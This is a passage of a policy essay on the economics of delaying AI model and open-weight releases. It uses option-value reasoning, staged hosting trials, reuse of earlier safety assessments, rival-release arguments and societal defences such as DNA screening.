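This is a stricter test than asking whether a release does more good than harm. Suppose the model's total benefit is 10, of which 1 would come during the delay. Releasing now is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 on average, which is better than never releasing, but waiting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. So a developer can be wrong to release a model today even if its benefits outweigh its risks.

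Companies may already be reasoning this way about their own interests. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses related mathematics to model the timing of AI releases. In the model, long quiet periods alternate with bursts of reversible patches, and changes that are harder to reverse come less often. But the model is about reputation and financing, and a company's losses from a bad release can be much smaller than the public's.

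### What the delay has to reveal

Waiting isn't worthwhile if it reveals nothing. The developer gives up 1 and then faces the same 5% chance of losing 50, so the release is worth 6.5 instead of 7.5. Most delays would reveal some of these flaws but not all. If the extra checks would catch a fraction d of them, waiting is worthwhile only when d × p × L is greater than B. With the numbers above, d has to be more than 40%.

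The information must also be able to change the decision. Fisher points out that it is valuable only because the decision-maker can still postpone the project. If a developer will publish on a fixed date whatever the tests show, the results cannot help it decide whether to release, although they might help defenders. So it helps to decide before testing which results would stop a release, as METR urged OpenAI to do.

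Waiting can cause damage too. In the OECD's example of global warming, postponing action avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but the warming that continues in the meantime may also be irreversible. Similarly, withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws could leave defenders exposed to attackers who already have another tool. Any such harm makes B larger.

The example is also sensitive to p, which is a guess. If the chance of a flaw is 0.5% instead of 5%, pL falls to 0.25 and the developer should release now. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, the value of waiting mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same may well be true of AI models, since nobody has a good estimate of p or L.

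### When an earlier assessment still applies

A developer that releases a model every few weeks can't repeat every test each time, and it doesn't need to if an earlier result still holds. Research on self-driving cars shows how much reusing earlier results depends on confidence that the new version is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car whose software changes from version A to version B. The goal is to be 95% confident that B causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Version A has already driven about 69 million miles without a death.

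| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
| Certain | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs far more driving than A did, because A's assessment also relied on strong engineering reasons to believe it was safe. For B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A. The paper also warns against relying on a record of improvement, because a system can get better over time even if some updates make it worse.

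AI developers can't copy this calculation because they can't count catastrophes per mile. But they face the same problem if they have a lot of evidence about an old model and only a moderately good reason to think the new one is no more dangerous.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the systemic-risk part of the EU code of practice, lets signatories reuse assessments that are still appropriate. They must update the assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier case for safety. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. For their most capable models, signatories must generally also update their reports every six months.

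The code's shorter route for "similarly safe or safer" models could spread a mistake. If the model a developer used for comparison turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. By then, a developer that releases models often might have several on the market that relied on the same assessment. It could withdraw the hosted ones in the meantime, but not any whose weights it had published.

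Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At its 2026 release pace, that is about one report for every four to eight launches. It also publishes a separate analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. This is better than comparing each model only with the one before, because small improvements will eventually add up to a significant one, but Anthropic itself judges what is significant.

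One argument for assessing models less often is that each assessment can be more careful. Anthropic (2026) explains in a history of its policy that it used to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. The extra days improved the evaluations, and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

A developer has to know which version a piece of evidence came from to reuse it safely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends dating each piece of evidence, linking it to earlier versions, and setting alert thresholds for continuous measurements. Staff can then see which parts of the argument an update affects. For example, a change to a classifier calls for new jailbreak tests but probably not for new tests of the underlying model's biology knowledge.

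Publishing the weights of a hosted model is a larger change, even if the weights stay the same. Results about the model's abilities still apply if the testers removed its safeguards first, but results about classifiers and account bans don't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) discusses the equivalent problem for cars that move to a new area, where weather and traffic data may show that hazards are less common than before, whereas publishing a model makes its conditions more hazardous.

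### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

Unlike the owner of a forest, a developer can put a model into use, learn from the results and still take it back. In a staged release, it does this with a hosted version before publishing the weights. Suppose grave flaws take 10 days to find on average, with the same chance on each day. A two-week trial would then find about 75% of them, and a 30-day trial about 95%. If a two-week delay means a loss of 1, the shorter trial needs to find only 40% of the flaws to be worthwhile. The loss might be smaller, since people could use the hosted version in the meantime.

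But some flaws won't appear in a hosted trial. Ordinary users don't see what the model could do if it were fine-tuned for misuse, and a patient attacker would wait until the weights were released. If only half of the grave flaws can appear in hosted use, the two-week trial finds about 38% of them, which is slightly too few. The developer would also need to do worst-case fine-tuning during the trial, or let vetted outsiders do it on its servers.

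It would also have to publish the same version it hosted. Experience with Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1, for example, is only partial evidence about Muse Spark 1.2.

A trial can also give selected defenders a head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that they put protection in place before the weights come out and before a sophisticated adversary gets an equally good model elsewhere. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the trial lasts τ years, the chance is

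μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. Commey's main example is more favourable, because defenders need a little under five months and adversaries a little over a year. A six-month trial would then succeed about 60% of the time, and a two-week trial like Z.ai's about 9%. The inputs in both examples are illustrative.

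### Whether others will release anyway

A common objection to waiting is that a rival will soon publish something just as dangerous. Commey replies that restricting a model delays only the people who have no other way to get one. A state agency might steal a comparable model, distil one or use a foreign release. A petty criminal or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have none of these options.

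In Commey's main example, a sophisticated adversary has a 39% chance of still having no substitute for the model after a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start would help the defender more than the adversary. But it would also help opportunistic criminals, almost all of whom might otherwise have had no substitute.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, developer control of the model in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions and are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges for the inputs, developer control did best in 32.3% of cases, nearly as many as publishing with safeguards (33.4%).

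If a rival will publish an equivalent model next month, withholding this one prevents only a month of harm. That makes L much smaller, and a long delay is hard to justify. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a developer whose model is no better than what is already available, but weak for one that is well ahead. It also depends on a prediction about what rivals will do, which can be partly self-fulfilling if each developer publishes because it expects the others to.

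Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. The company doesn't commit to following its strictest recommendations unilaterally, because it fears that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. But it promises to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until the company has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

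### Whether to strengthen society's defences instead

Another objection is that the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that a developer's control over its model shouldn't be the main protection against catastrophe. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix vulnerable software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Brooks compares powerful models to fire, which people shared widely while writing fire codes and building fire trucks.

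Unlike checks before release, such defences also work against models from developers who check nothing. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, they reduce L. With B = 1 and p = 5%, cutting L from 50 to below 20 would make it right to release immediately. But the defences have to be in place when the weights come out, and building them can take years.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. The estimate is very uncertain. The post puts the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", but a 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million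 deaths averages only 30,000 deaths a year.

The post suggests that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of this risk, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut it to a half or a third. It predicts that screening will be less effective once models can substantially help with research on new weapons.

Its author still thinks that publishing models at the lower level probably does more good than harm. Outside researchers could use them to study how to prevent AI takeover, which the author considers a much greater danger. But the author wouldn't campaign for such releases, and expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide much of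 the research benefit by publishing only small models.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that stronger defences must be paired with better safeguards and standards for release. Testing also helps the defences, since companies that screen DNA orders or protect power grids need to know what new models can do.

Brooks concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, and would let governments require outside evaluation and a documented decision before release. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should justify holding a model back. Brooks wants confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, whereas under Arrow and Fisher's rule, a 5% chance of a flaw can justify a short delay if the delay is likely to reveal it.
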